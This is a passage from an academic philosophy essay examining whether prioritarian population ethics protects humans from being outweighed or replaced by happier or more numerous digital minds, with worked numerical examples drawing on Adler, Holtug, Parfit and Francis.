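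Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) also reply to Kagan, without giving up unitarianism, in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* They compare spending ten dollars on a malaria net for a person with spending it on fancy cheese for a mouse. The mouse is worse off, but the person may gain so much more that a prioritarian should still buy the net. They also object that Kagan counts the same capacities twice, since a being with a richer mind already has more to gain and then gets extra weight for its status.

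But the malaria net argument equally favors a digital mind that could gain far more than a human from the same money. The argument works only if priority to the worse-off is moderate, and moderate priority gives humans little protection in the previous section's models. Giving humans strong priority over digital minds but mice only weak priority over humans would be hard to justify without treating humans as a special case.

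Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, doubts that our intuitions about mice have much to do with moral status. Fantasy elves have roughly human capacities, so on Kagan's view their status is about the same as ours, but they live many times longer. Few readers think that society should heavily favour humans to make up for their shorter lives. An elven philosopher could use Kagan's argument to infer that humans have a lower status than elves. Crummett's explanation is that people tend to ignore inequalities that arise naturally and object to those that people cause, such as the gap in life expectancy between Black and white Americans.

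Crummett takes no position on whether this tendency is justified. If it is, it helps short-lived digital minds more than it helps humans. A company that deletes a mind after a week is responsible for its short life, while the limits on humans' lifespans and pleasures are mostly natural. A standard prioritarian can't draw this distinction, because g depends only on how well off someone is.

### Well-being relative to capacity

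Vallentyne's own solution is for egalitarians to equalise "fortune", which is well-being relative to a being's cognitive capacities. A contented mouse may then be as fortunate as a contented human, in which case humans owe it less.

Prioritarians could also apply g to fortune. In a simple version of this idea, a being's fortune is the fraction of its maximum well-being that it has. A human at 90 out of 100 has a fortune of 0.9. A digital mind at 5,000 out of 10,000 has a fortune of 0.5, so it counts as worse off despite having more than 50 times as much well-being. Suppose a small amount of money could give either the human one unit of well-being or the digital mind 100 units. At ε = 2, a prioritarian who applies g to ordinary well-being values the human's gain about 31 times as highly as the digital mind's, while one who applies g to fortune values the digital mind's gain about three times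 as highly as the human's.

Relative measures would also strengthen the claims of minds that owners delete quickly. If capacity includes how long a being could live, a mind that could have lasted ten thousand years is very unfortunate to last only one. Humans would fare better against very simple minds. A mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist already has everything it is capable of wanting, so it would have no claim to priority.

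The Practical Ethics post argues that the proposal has unacceptable consequences for humans with severe cognitive disabilities. Their capacities may be similar to those of some animals, so they could count as fortunate at a level of well-being that would be very low for anyone else. McMahan's *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996) considers the related problem of whether the usual arguments for compensating people for natural disadvantages apply to severe congenital cognitive impairments. Vallentyne could set a threshold of capacity above which everyone's well-being counts in the same way, but the post expresses doubt that anyone can find a non-arbitrary one.

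A further problem is that engineers can change a digital mind's capacities directly. If an update doubled the greatest happiness a mind could reach but left its actual life unchanged, its fortune would fall by half and its claim to help would grow stronger. A company could also weaken its digital workers' claims by removing their ability to be happier than they already are.

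## Does priority to the worse-off favour creating digital minds in place of humans?

The discussion so far has covered only how to divide resources between humans and digital minds that already exist. But a society could also choose whether to use its energy and materials to support another generation of humans or to run digital minds instead. For a total prioritarian, a neutral life and a being who never exists both add zero to the value of the outcome.

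Priority to the worse-off protects existing humans because they are badly off compared with happier digital minds. It does much less to stop digital minds from replacing future generations, because if nobody creates the next generation of humans, there will be no badly off humans to receive priority.

### Swapping humans for happier minds

The principle of *beneficent replacement* holds that replacing one happy human with ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's well-being, makes any population better. The figures are stipulated, on the assumption that the resources for one human life could sustain the ten minds.

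Suppose the human's welfare is 100, so each digital mind's is 10,000. The ten minds have a total welfare of 100,000, which a utilitarian values 1,000 times as highly as the human's. With a square-root g, the human scores 10 and each digital mind scores 100, so the ten minds score 1,000 in total. Giving priority to the worse-off cuts the digital minds' advantage from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 100, which still leaves them far ahead.

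Suppose a world contains only 100 such humans, and we replace them one at a time, each with ten digital minds. The first replacement leaves 99 humans and ten digital minds, and the last leaves 1,000 digital minds and no humans. If each population is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A), then the population without humans is the best of all.

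Someone who wants to keep at least a few humans must therefore find a swap that doesn't improve things. Total prioritarians can't, because they accept separability, which means that the value a life adds doesn't depend on other lives. Each swap adds 990 to the score, whether it replaces the first human or the last.

Stronger priority doesn't help either, as the ε family of weighting functions shows.

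| Strength of priority | Value of the ten digital minds, as a multiple of the human's |
|---|---|
| ε = 0 (utilitarian) | 1,000 |
| ε = 0.25 | 316 |
| ε = 0.5 (square root) | 100 |
| ε = 0.75 | 32 |
| ε = 0.9 | 16 |
| ε just below 1 | Just above 10 |

The multiple can never fall below ten on this or any other rising function with its zero at the neutral level, because there are ten digital minds, and each is happier than the human and so must count for at least as much.

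### Priority discounts happiness but not numbers

As with the hundred copies of one mind, a square-root g gives a higher score when the same well-being is divided among more minds. Here are the scores for 100,000 units.

| Number of minds | Well-being of each | Total well-being | Square-root score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 316 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
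| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Ten million minds at 0.01 each would score a million. So compared with a utilitarian, a prioritarian has much less reason to want a single utility monster and much more reason to want a large number of minds.

Priority also makes it harder for a few giant minds to be better than vast numbers of tiny ones. For a utilitarian, the giant minds are better only if doubling a mind's resources more than doubles its well-being, whereas for a prioritarian with a square-root g, doubling the resources has to more than quadruple well-being.

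Giving priority to the worse-off can therefore protect humans from replacement by some kinds of digital minds but strengthen the case for replacement by others. Suppose the resources for one human could support n digital minds, each K times as well off as the human. Replacement multiplies total well-being by nK, but the square-root score by only n√K.

| Digital minds per human replaced (n) | Well-being of each, relative to a human (K) | Change in total well-being | Change in square-root score |
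|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | × 1,000 | × 100 |
| 0.01 (one mind replaces 100 humans) | 1,000 | × 10 | × 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.1 | × 10 | × 32 |
| 100 | 0.005 | × 0.5 | × 7.1 |

In the second row, a giant mind uses as many resources as 100 humans, and a prioritarian would keep the humans while a utilitarian would replace them. In the last row, the digital minds have half the total well-being of the humans they replace, so a utilitarian would keep the humans, but a prioritarian prefers the digital minds by about seven to one.

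Since software is easy to copy, the cases with many digital minds per human may be more realistic. If so, giving priority to the worse-off could make humans less secure than utilitarianism would.

### Why possible beings come before happy humans

Holtug (2007), in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, derives the more general result that prioritarianism favours creating someone with a positive level of well-being l over giving l units of well-being to an existing person who is already above zero.

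A new life starts with no well-being, and prioritarianism gives each unit of well-being added to a life less weight than the one before. An existing person already has the units that count the most, so a further unit for them counts for less than the first unit in a new life.

Suppose the benefit is ten units of wellbeing and g is the square root function. Creating someone with a wellbeing of 10 is then worth 3.16, raising an existing person from 10 to 20 is worth 1.31, and raising one from 100 to 110 is worth 0.49. A utilitarian would value all three equally.

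Holtug stresses that possible people get no extra weight for being merely possible, because only their level of well-being matters. The result therefore favours new humans as much as new digital minds at the same level, and an existing human whose life is below zero still has a stronger claim than either. But it counts against humans who already live well. If the same resources could either raise a human from 100 to 110 or create a digital mind at 10, the prioritarian creates the mind, although it would be much less happy than the human and would gain no more well-being from them.

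The same holds for longer lives. Suppose a human has had 50 units of well-being so far and would get another 50 by living to old age. Saving their life is worth 2.93, because it raises their lifetime total from 50 to 100. Creating a new being with 50 units is worth 7.07. A prioritarian could still accept a rule against letting people die to make room for others, but would rank replacement as the better outcome even if the newcomers were no happier than the people they replaced.

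### The repugnant and super-repugnant conclusions

Total utilitarians have to accept Parfit's *repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, because it would have more total well-being. Prioritarians have to accept what Holtug calls the *super-repugnant conclusion*, that the larger population can be better even if it has less total well-being.

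Adler (2009), in *Future Generations*, proves that total prioritarians always need fewer additional people than utilitarians do to reach the repugnant conclusion. Suppose N people live at a high level L. The number of people at a very low level L* that would be just as good is N × L/L* for a utilitarian and N × g(L)/g(L*) for a prioritarian. The prioritarian number is always smaller because g rises most steeply near zero, so a life at L* has more than its proportional share of the value of a life at L.

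A utilitarian needs more than a trillion lives at well-being level 1 to outweigh ten billion people at level 100. A prioritarian with a square-root g needs just over 100 billion, so the world they rank as better could have little more than a tenth of the total well-being. If the lives are at only 0.01, the utilitarian needs more than 100 trillion and the prioritarian just over one trillion. The prioritarian's trillion lives would have about 1 per cent of the original total well-being.

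It is much easier to imagine this many digital minds than this many humans. If competition pushed digital workers' wages down to their running costs, as Shulman and Bostrom fear, many of these workers might have lives only just above neutral. A prioritarian could then have to say that it would be better if enough of these minds existed instead of ten billion flourishing humans.

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal proofs show we can avoid the repugnant conclusion only by rejecting some other principle. That makes the repugnant conclusion easier to accept, but it is a weaker defence of the super-repugnant conclusion, which total utilitarians avoid. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, considers the super-repugnant conclusion more implausible than the repugnant one. The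 super-repugnant conclusion is an extreme case of welfare diffusion, in which a smaller total of well-being is spread more thinly over more beings.

Adler tentatively accepts the repugnant conclusion. On his view, existing can be better for someone than never existing, so each extra person in the larger population has a claim, though a weak one, to the outcome in which they exist. He asks why enough of these claims should not outweigh the smaller population's claims to keep its high quality of life. Many philosophers would reply that nobody is worse off for never having existed, so people who never exist have no claims.

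Holtug adds that such conclusions are less disturbing when everyone is better off. Adding 900 to every life in the example makes the choice one between ten billion people at 1,000 and a larger number at 901. A utilitarian would then need about 11.1 billion people at 901 to match the ten billion at 1,000, and a square-root prioritarian would need about 10.5 billion. Few people would find either conclusion repugnant. Holtug thinks this is partly because the worse-off are doing well, and that prioritarianism explains this better than utilitarianism.

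Unlike the repugnant conclusion, beneficent replacement doesn't involve anyone with a poor life. The digital minds are far happier than the humans they replace, so if replacing the humans is wrong, it must be wrong for a different reason. Two common ways of avoiding the repugnant conclusion therefore do little to protect humans from replacement.

One way is to rank worlds by the average of g instead of the sum. The average would rise from 10 to 100 as digital minds replaced all the humans. Adler also finds some consequences of averaging very counterintuitive. It can favour adding people whose lives are worse than nothing, if this raises an average that is even lower, and it violates separability.

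The other way is to set a "critical level" above zero and count a new life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds that level. With the square-root function, the critical level would have to be at least 12,100 to stop the swap from being an improvement, which is 121 times the human's well-being and higher than the digital minds' 10,000. With a critical level that high, it would be better if neither the humans nor the digital minds existed.

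### Where the curve has to cross zero

Adler's proof assumes that g is zero at the neutral level. If we added 5 to the square-root function, creating someone whose life was slightly below that level could count as an improvement. If we subtracted 5, creating anyone with a life below 25 would make the world worse, which amounts to setting a critical level of 25.

Some weighting functions cannot meet this condition. The logarithm, for example, falls without limit as well-being approaches zero, so it has no finite value at the neutral level, and adding a constant doesn't give it one. It equals zero at a well-being of 1, but the level of well-being that counts as 1 depends on the unit of measurement. A human at 100 contributes 4.6. In units a thousand times as large, the same human would be at 0.1 and would contribute −2.3, so the world would apparently be better without them.

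The function −1/w has the same defect. With 1 added, it gives a value of nearly 1 to a blissful life and −999 to a life at w = 0.001, though the second life is also worth living. Creating one such being would be bad enough to outweigh creating 999 blissful ones.

Adler points out that this difficulty affects every function in the ε family with an ε of 1 or more, and he leaves it unresolved. It matters here because those values of ε protect existing humans best. Anyone who needs an ε of about 1.9 to agree with Nagel about the two children cannot simply use the same function to compare populations of different sizes.

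A prioritarian could use a similar curve that is finite at zero, such as the logarithm of 1 + w. The human at 100 then scores 4.6 and the ten digital minds together score 92, an advantage of 20 to 1. Shifting −1/w in the same way produces a function with a ceiling, which raises other questions. With either function, changing the unit of well-being can change the ranking, so the prioritarian gives up the property that Adler and Treich relied on in arguing for the ε family.

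Lives with negative well-being raise a further problem for prioritarianism. Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, argues that the simplest form of prioritarianism is untenable when populations vary, though he thinks some revised versions are more promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his argument as a challenge to applying priority to both positive and negative well-being.

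The square root shows how hard this can be. Its slope becomes infinitely steep as well-being falls to zero, and priority requires an even steeper slope below zero, which is impossible. If we instead turn the curve upside down below zero, so that a life at −100 scores −10 and a life at −1 scores −1, we give priority to the least miserable. Relieving someone at −1 by one unit is then worth 1, while relieving someone at −100 by one unit is worth only about 0.05.

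### The risk of creating miserable minds

Holtug once found total utilitarianism more plausible than prioritarianism as a view about population, though he preferred prioritarianism in other cases. He later changed his mind, largely because of what prioritarianism implies about lives not worth living.

Both theories imply the *negative repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worse than nothing would be worse than ten billion people in extreme misery. But prioritarianism requires more of these slightly bad lives to outweigh the extreme misery, because it gives extra weight to more severe misery.

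To put numbers on this, we need a function defined for both positive and negative well-being. One is √(10,000 + w) − 100, where w is a person's well-being, as long as nobody's is below −10,000. If the ten billion are at −10,000, a utilitarian thinks 100 trillion lives at −1 would be equally bad. A prioritarian who uses this function thinks it would take about 200 trillion.

Prioritarianism also implies what Holtug calls the *weak asymmetry*, that preventing a life at welfare level −l matters more than creating a life at l. On the same function, a life at 10,000 adds 41 and a life at −10,000 subtracts 100, so one mind at −10,000 outweighs two at 10,000. Francis, who otherwise criticises total prioritarianism, finds it plausible that creating equal numbers of people at x and −x is worse than creating nobody.

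Some philosophers accept a stronger asymmetry, on which creating happy people does not make the world better at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this seems to imply it would be better if people stopped having children, since some children will have bad lives and the happiness of the others could never make up for that. The weak asymmetry avoids this implication because happy lives still count in favour of having children.

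Holtug uses the weak asymmetry to moderate the prioritarian case for population growth. He expects very large populations to have a much lower standard of living, unequal distribution to push many people's welfare below zero, and poverty to lead to theft, rebellion and war. His argument is about humans who compete for food and other goods. It would apply to digital minds if their owners neglected or overworked them, but it would apply less if engineers could leave out the capacity for intense suffering.

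Suppose the swap of one human at 100 for ten digital minds is repeated on a large scale, and a fraction of the minds turn out to be at −10,000 instead of 10,000. A utilitarian would favour the programme until almost half the minds were miserable. On the function above, a prioritarian would oppose it once more than about 29 per cent were. The prioritarian's limit is substantially lower, but it still allows more than a quarter of the new minds to suffer terribly. If engineers could guarantee that no mind would fall below −100, both would favour replacing the humans even if 98 per cent of the digital minds had lives not worth living.

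## Can prioritarians decline to count beings who do not yet exist?

Total prioritarians favour replacing humans with happier digital minds because they count every being in the worlds they compare, including beings who will exist only if someone creates them. A prioritarian could decline to count these possible beings, since priority to the worse-off seems to be about sharing benefits among people, and a mind that nobody creates is not deprived of anything.

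In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) limits the priority view to cases in which the same people would exist in every outcome. He thinks we need other principles when different people would exist in different outcomes. He also denies that possible people would be badly off if they never existed, which has been suggested as a prioritarian reason to have children.

If Parfit is right, the priority view favours neither the digital minds nor another generation of humans, so the choice between them depends on other principles. If those principles are total utilitarian, humans are no safer, because total utilitarians favour replacing humans with happier digital minds even more strongly than total prioritarians do.

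The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Michael Otsuka and Shlomi Segall among the critics of Parfit's restriction. One criticism is that the restriction is unjustified. Prioritarians hold that a benefit's importance depends on its size and on how well off the recipient is in absolute terms. A child who will exist whatever we do and a child whose existence depends on our choice can have equally good lives. To treat them differently, a prioritarian must appeal to something else, such as whether anyone gains or loses from the choice. But someone who thinks this is what matters seems to hold a different theory, about the competing claims of particular people.

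### Francis's proof

Francis grants Parfit that the priority view might apply only to comparisons between worlds with the same people. He argues that prioritarians are still committed to welfare diffusion, because their view conflicts with two plausible principles about populations of different sizes.

He needs one part of prioritarianism, *strong Pigou-Dalton*, which holds that moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement even if a little well-being is lost in the transfer. *Mere addition* is the principle that adding people with lives worth living, while leaving everyone else as they were, does not make the world worse, though it need not make it better.

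*Different-number egalitarian dominance* rules out welfare diffusion. Suppose everyone in a smaller population has an equally good life, and a larger population would include all of them but give every member a worse life than that. If the smaller population also has more total well-being, the principle implies that it is at least as good as the larger one.

Francis proves that no transitive ranking can satisfy all three principles. Suppose that Ann could live alone at 100, or that Ann and Ben could both exist. Strong Pigou-Dalton implies that Ann at 50 with Ben at just under 50 is better than Ann at 100 with Ben at just above 0, as long as the loss in total well-being is small enough. Dominance implies that Ann alone at 100 is at least as good as the pair at 50 and just under 50, because 100 is higher than either person's level and slightly higher than their total. A transitive ranking must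 therefore put Ann alone at 100 above Ann at 100 with Ben at just above 0. This contradicts mere addition, because the second world only adds Ben, whose life is worth living.

With a loss small enough for a square-root g, the scores show which principle each kind of prioritarian gives up.

| World | Total well-being | Sum of √w | Average of √w | Sum of √w with a critical level of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
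| Ann at 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Ann at 50, Ben at 49 | 99 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Ann at 100, Ben at 1 | 101 | 11 | 5.5 | 1 |

Total prioritarians keep mere addition and reject dominance, so they prefer the second world to the first. The other two kinds of prioritarian reject mere addition here and think Ben's existence makes the world worse.

Francis shows that the proof also works if dominance applies only to very large populations. This matters because it might seem reasonable to prefer two people to one, even at some cost in total well-being. He expects many prioritarians to think that raising two people from 1 to 20 is better than raising one person from 20 to 100. If so, and if mere addition is true, thirty billion people at 20 would be no worse than ten billion at 100, even though the larger population would have 40 per cent less total well-being. Francis finds this hard to believe.

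The twenty billion newcomers could be digital minds. Ten billion humans would then each lose four fifths of their well-being to make room for them, and a prioritarian could not call the result worse. The humans exist in both worlds, so this objection does not appeal to the interests of people who might never have been born.

### Why not just reject mere addition?

Egalitarians have a natural reason to reject mere addition, because adding Ben at welfare level 1 to a world with Ann at 100 creates inequality. Prioritarians can't give this reason, since they care only about people's absolute levels. Ben's level is low, but his life is worth living.

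Francis also gives a more formal argument from separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which outcome is better. Suppose that adding Ben at 50 makes some world worse. If separability holds, adding Ben at 50 makes every world worse, including a world that contains only Ann at −0.01. But a world with Ann and Ben both at 0.01 seems better than one with only Ann at −0.01, because both lives in the first are worth living and the only life in the second is not. So a world with Ann and Ben both at 0.01 must be better than one with Ann at −0.01 and Ben at 50.

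This would mean that Ann's gain of 0.02 outweighs Ben's loss of 49.99, and the argument works however small we make Ann's gain. A prioritarian who rejects mere addition in this way would have to spare one person a pinprick that would push them just below the neutral level, even if trillions of others then suffered far greater harms but stayed above it. Few prioritarians want to give anyone's small gains such absolute priority.

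Parfit suggested "quarantining" problems of this kind. We can trust a theory about finite amounts of suffering and happiness even if nobody knows how to extend it to infinite amounts, so perhaps we can also trust prioritarianism without knowing how to extend it to new people. Francis thinks this defence works only if every theory faces equally bad problems. Total utilitarianism avoids welfare diffusion, so the problem counts against prioritarianism in particular, though total utilitarianism has other problems.

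A prioritarian might also doubt that anyone has reliable intuitions about total well-being. Francis mostly uses a scale of good years, on which a life at level 100 is as good as a hundred years of constant good quality. On a more technical scale, such as one derived from choices between gambles, it is harder to say whether a loss of total well-being is serious. But Francis replies that it is then equally hard to say whether equal benefits matter more when they go to the worse-off, as prioritarians believe.

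Francis takes seriously the option of giving priority only to those below the neutral level. This view is compatible with mere addition and dominance, but it amounts to total utilitarianism whenever all lives are worth living. Humans with good lives would then lose any priority over happier digital minds, including the priority that protects existing humans' resources.

### Averages and critical levels

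Holtug lists several ways utilitarians have tried to avoid the repugnant conclusion and notes that prioritarians could use them all, though he finds none of them very plausible. Two of them change the formula but still count everyone in each world.

Average prioritarians divide the sum of g by the number of beings. This avoids welfare diffusion and stops crowds of barely happy minds from replacing humans. In a world of 100 humans at welfare 100, replacing one of them with a thousand digital minds at welfare 1 lowers the average of √w from 10 to about 1.8. But average prioritarians still favour swapping each human for ten far happier minds, because each swap raises the average.

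Average prioritarians would also object to humans in a world of blissful digital minds, even if the humans used no resources that anyone else needed. Adding one human with a well-being of 100 to a thousand minds with a well-being of 10,000 each lowers the priority-weighted average from 100 to 99.9. On this measure, it would have been better if the human had never existed, even though the human's life is happy.

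Some philosophers make the value of an extra life depend on population size, so that total wellbeing matters more when there are few people and average wellbeing matters more when there are many. This wouldn't help humans much in a large digital civilisation, since humans would lower the average.

Critical-level prioritarians score each life as g(w) − g(c), where c is the critical level. Taking g to be the square root, the table gives the resulting values for one human and for two groups of digital minds that might replace that human.

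| Critical level | One human at 100 | Ten digital minds at 10,000 | A thousand digital minds at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 5 | 950 | −4,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 900 | −9,000 |
| 10,000 | −90 | 0 | −99,000 |
| 14,400 | −110 | −200 | −119,000 |

Even a modest critical level gives strong protection against the crowd in the last column, but no such protection against super-beneficiaries. At a critical level of 10,000, the digital minds add no value, but replacing the human is still an improvement because the human's life now lowers the world's value. In the last row, replacing the human is no longer an improvement, but an empty world would be better than either outcome.

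A critical level also has to be close to the welfare level of the minds it should exclude. At c = 5, a hundred minds at 10 would have a combined value of about 93, compared with about 8 for the human. Raising c to 25 would exclude them, but adding a human life at 16 would then make the world worse too.

A critical level does not avoid welfare diffusion altogether either. Francis gives the example of one person at 100 and another at 1,001. Prioritarians would presumably think it better if both were at 500, although this lowers the total by 101. If the critical level is 25, adding the person at 100 to a population of one at 1,001 is an improvement, so two people at 500 (a score of 34.7) are also better than one at 1,001 (26.6). With a higher critical level, similar cases arise at higher welfare levels, unless no life is ever good enough to be worth adding.

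### Counting only those who exist either way

Another possible repair is to limit whose well-being counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two versions. One counts only *necessary people*, who exist in all the outcomes we are comparing, and the other counts only *actual people*, who have existed, exist now or will exist.

Counting only necessary people protects existing humans very well before anyone creates digital minds. Suppose that creating ten minds at 10,000 would require lowering an existing human from 100 to 64. A total prioritarian with a square-root g would weigh a loss of 2 against a gain of 1,000. If only necessary people count, only the loss counts, so it is better not to create the minds, however many there would be and however happy.

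Future generations of humans get no such protection. If existing people could have either human children or digital successors, and would be equally well off either way, then neither the children nor the successors are necessary people, and neither outcome is better. If existing people would be slightly better off with digital successors, perhaps because digital minds would take better care of them in old age, replacement is the better outcome. Even having no successors at all would be better if existing people preferred to spend the money on themselves.

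If only actual people count, then who counts in the next generation depends on what we choose. If we have children, they are actual people, and their happiness counts in favour of what we did. The same is true of digital minds if we create them instead. Whichever we choose, we can say afterwards that our successors matter and that the beings we didn't create do not.

Both restrictions stop helping humans once digital minds exist. Those minds exist whatever we then decide about sharing resources, so their well-being counts in the same way as that of humans. A digital mind that is a thousand times as efficient as a human has no claim on the human's resources before it exists, but once it does, a prioritarian with a square-root g would give it 99.9 per cent of them.

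A human who foresees this has a reason to stop anyone from creating the mind, since the whole course of events would be worse for a necessary person. But this reason doesn't help if somebody else has already created the mind. It is also easy to overlook if the first digital minds run on spare hardware and take nothing from humans.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that extra hardware that speeds up an existing digital mind benefits that mind, so even people who give no weight to creating happy beings would have to count the extra subjective time. At low speeds, they expect the gains to be roughly proportional to the money spent. A small number of early digital minds could therefore become super-beneficiaries without anyone creating more.

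### Strong and weak person-affecting views

These restrictions are examples of *person-affecting* views, which give special importance to whether an outcome is better or worse for particular people. On a strong version, one world can be better than another only if it is better for someone. On a weak version, it can also be better in other ways.

The strong version blocks beneficent replacement if nobody benefits from coming into existence, because there is then nobody for whom the swap is better. On this version, the two worlds must be incomparable rather than equally good. Suppose the human world and the digital world were equally good, and we then made one of the digital minds a hundred times happier. The improved digital world would be better than the original one, and so better than the human world. But nobody in the digital world exists in the human world, so there is nobody for whom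 it is better, which contradicts the strong version. Since the worlds are incomparable, the strong version can't support the judgement that a future without humans would be worse.

The strong version also has trouble with cases that don't involve digital minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who can conceive a child now whose life would be barely worth living, or wait a couple of months and conceive a different child who would be happy. It seems clearly better to wait, but if she doesn't, the first child is not worse off for existing and the second never exists to be made worse off. An engineer choosing between two designs for a new mind, one ecstatic and one mildly content, would face the same problem.

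On the weak version, waiting can be better overall because the second child would have more well-being. But the greater well-being of digital minds then supports replacement in the same way. Suppose that new beings count for only 1 per cent as much as existing ones, and that g is the square root function. If an existing human's well-being falls from 100 to 0, total value falls by 10. Ten new digital minds with well-being of 10,000 each would add 1,000, which the discount reduces to 10. With eleven such minds, sacrificing the human makes the world better. A steeper discount would only raise the number of minds required.

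### One theory for existing beings and another for new ones

Holtug considers a compromise he calls *pluralist prioritarianism*. It applies prioritarianism to beings who exist in both of the outcomes we are comparing, and another theory, such as total utilitarianism, to those who exist in only one. Total utilitarianism does not imply the super-repugnant conclusion, so a version that uses it avoids that conclusion when no one exists in both outcomes.

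The weight of someone's well-being now depends on which outcomes we are comparing, which makes the ranking intransitive. Holtug shows this with three outcomes. To put numbers on them, suppose g is 20√w, which gives more weight than utilitarianism does to small benefits for people whose well-being is below 100.

| Outcome | Human | First digital mind | Second digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 25 | Does not exist |
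| B | 60 | 60 | Does not exist |
| C | 60 | Does not exist | 60 |

A and B contain the same two beings, so we apply g to both. B scores about 310 and A scores 300, so B is better. B and C are equally good, because the human is at 60 in each, and each also has a digital mind at 60 that does not exist in the other. C should therefore be better than A. But when we compare A and C, we apply g only to the human. The human's gain from being in A rather than C counts for about 45, while the second mind in C has only 35 more units of well-being than the first mind in A, so A is better than C.

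This problem could easily arise with digital minds. A mind's low well-being gives it priority if a company can only improve that mind's life, but not if the company can replace it with a new mind.

Even apart from the intransitivity, pluralist prioritarianism would protect humans very little. It applies total utilitarianism to both future humans and future digital minds, and total utilitarianism favours the digital minds. It gives priority to an existing human with welfare of 100, but on the function above that person's whole life is worth 200, while creating ten digital minds with welfare of 10,000 each is worth 100,000.

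### If existing can be better than never existing

Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, treats the person-affecting approach more sympathetically. He ranks outcomes by individuals' gains and losses. On his account, anyone who does better in one outcome than in another has a claim to the first, and the strength of that claim can depend on how much they would gain and how badly off they would otherwise be. He distinguishes between theories on which existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing and theories on which the two can't be compared.

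If existence and nonexistence can't be compared, we cannot rank a world of people with wonderful lives above a world of different people with terrible lives. Adler considers this "too counterintuitive to be believed". He therefore prefers a theory that allows the comparison, though he accepts that it is controversial.

Adler answers the objection that nobody is worse off for never having existed with an argument from Gustaf Arrhenius, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Holtug. If someone exists, it can be true that existing is better for them than never existing. This can be true even though, if they had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom things were worse. Adler can then treat never existing as equivalent to a life at the neutral level when he works out how strong a claim is.

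This approach supports total prioritarianism over the average and critical-level versions. If adding someone with a good life affects nobody else, the new person has a claim to the world in which they exist, and nobody has a claim against it. The addition is therefore an improvement, whereas the other two versions may imply that it makes the world worse.

The result is bad for humans, because a theory based on what is better for individuals implies that a thousand barely happy digital minds would be better than ten flourishing humans. Suppose that ten humans each have a well-being of 100. Adding 990 digital minds at the neutral level leaves the value of the world unchanged, because such lives are no better or worse for them than never existing. Sharing the total well-being equally, so that all thousand beings are at 1, is then an improvement by the Pigou-Dalton principle. Adler's approach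 also implies that only the pattern of well-being matters, not who has it, so a thousand digital minds at 1 would be just as good as this mixed population.

This argument requires that we can measure well-being on a single scale. Adler discusses a possible exception, adapted from Teruji Thomas, in which well-being consists of knowledge and pleasure, and any gain in knowledge outweighs any amount of pleasure. No number of minds with a little pleasure but only the neutral amount of knowledge could then outweigh humans who know more. This would protect humans from replacement by very simple minds. But digital minds with superhuman knowledge, which Shulman and Bostrom think are possible, would have an even greater advantage over humans than they would on a single scale.

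Adler argues that only well-being should affect the strength of a claim. This rules out species membership, so a prioritarian who accepts his view could not treat claims as stronger because they are human. Part of his argument is that weighting claims by other features leads to contradictions if a person's status can change, as it could if people were able to upload their minds to computers.

Suppose that biological humans have stronger claims than digital minds, and that either Ann or Ben will upload. One of them will have a well-being level of 100 and the other a level of 50. It is then better if the person who stays biological is at 100, which means Ben if Ann uploads and Ann if Ben uploads. But if Ann and Ben would each have the same well-being whoever uploads, then who uploads makes no difference to either of them, so on a person-affecting view it can't matter morally. It would then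 be both better and worse if Ben, rather than Ann, were at 100. The contradiction disappears if people keep their human status when they upload, but then the strength of a mind's claim would depend on its origin. Adler finds it implausible that the weight of someone's well-being should depend on a fact so completely outside their control.

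## Does a ceiling on how much one mind can matter block replacement?

Restricting whose well-being counts does little to prevent replacement. A prioritarian could instead count everyone but limit how much any one being can add to the value of a world. This limit might seem to protect humans from super-beneficiaries, because on most theories a single mind could add more value than all of humanity if it were happy enough.

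### The monstrous conclusion

The *monstrous conclusion* is that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one that consists of a single individual. Nozick's utility monster takes resources from people who already exist, so we can object to the harm or the inequality. In the monstrous conclusion, the individual lives alone and the other people never exist, so if it still seems wrong to rank this world above one with billions of excellent lives, harm and inequality can't be the reason.

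Suppose the larger population is a hundred billion people, each with a well-being of 100. The table shows how well off a lone mind would have to be for its world to be better than theirs.

| Theory | The lone mind's well-being must exceed |
|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | 100 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, critical level 25 | About 7.5 trillion |
| Total utilitarianism | 10 trillion |
| Total prioritarianism, square root | A trillion trillion |
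| Total prioritarianism, logarithm of 1 + w | A number with about 200 billion digits |

Average utilitarians would prefer even a single mind at 101 to the hundred billion people. Theories that combine total and average well-being lead to the same conclusion for a mind at 11 trillion, which would have more of both. Prioritarians need a much happier monster than utilitarians do, but if g has no upper limit, some level of well-being is always high enough.

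Parfit doubted that we can imagine a life as good as the utility monster's. The number of people in the repugnant conclusion is also hard to imagine, but in both cases we can understand the claim that a large enough quantity would make the outcome better. The monster's life need not feel extraordinary, since it could instead be very long. If a well-being of 100 means a hundred good years, 10 trillion means 10 trillion good years. A mind running a million times as fast as a human brain could live through them in ten million calendar years.

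Total utilitarians could escape the conclusion if well-being itself had a maximum. Some philosophers doubt that prolonging a happy life can improve it without limit. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that pleasure is most intense when it takes up a mind's whole attention, but they reply that a larger, "more conscious" mind could plausibly contain more of such pleasure.

### Giving the weighting function an upper limit

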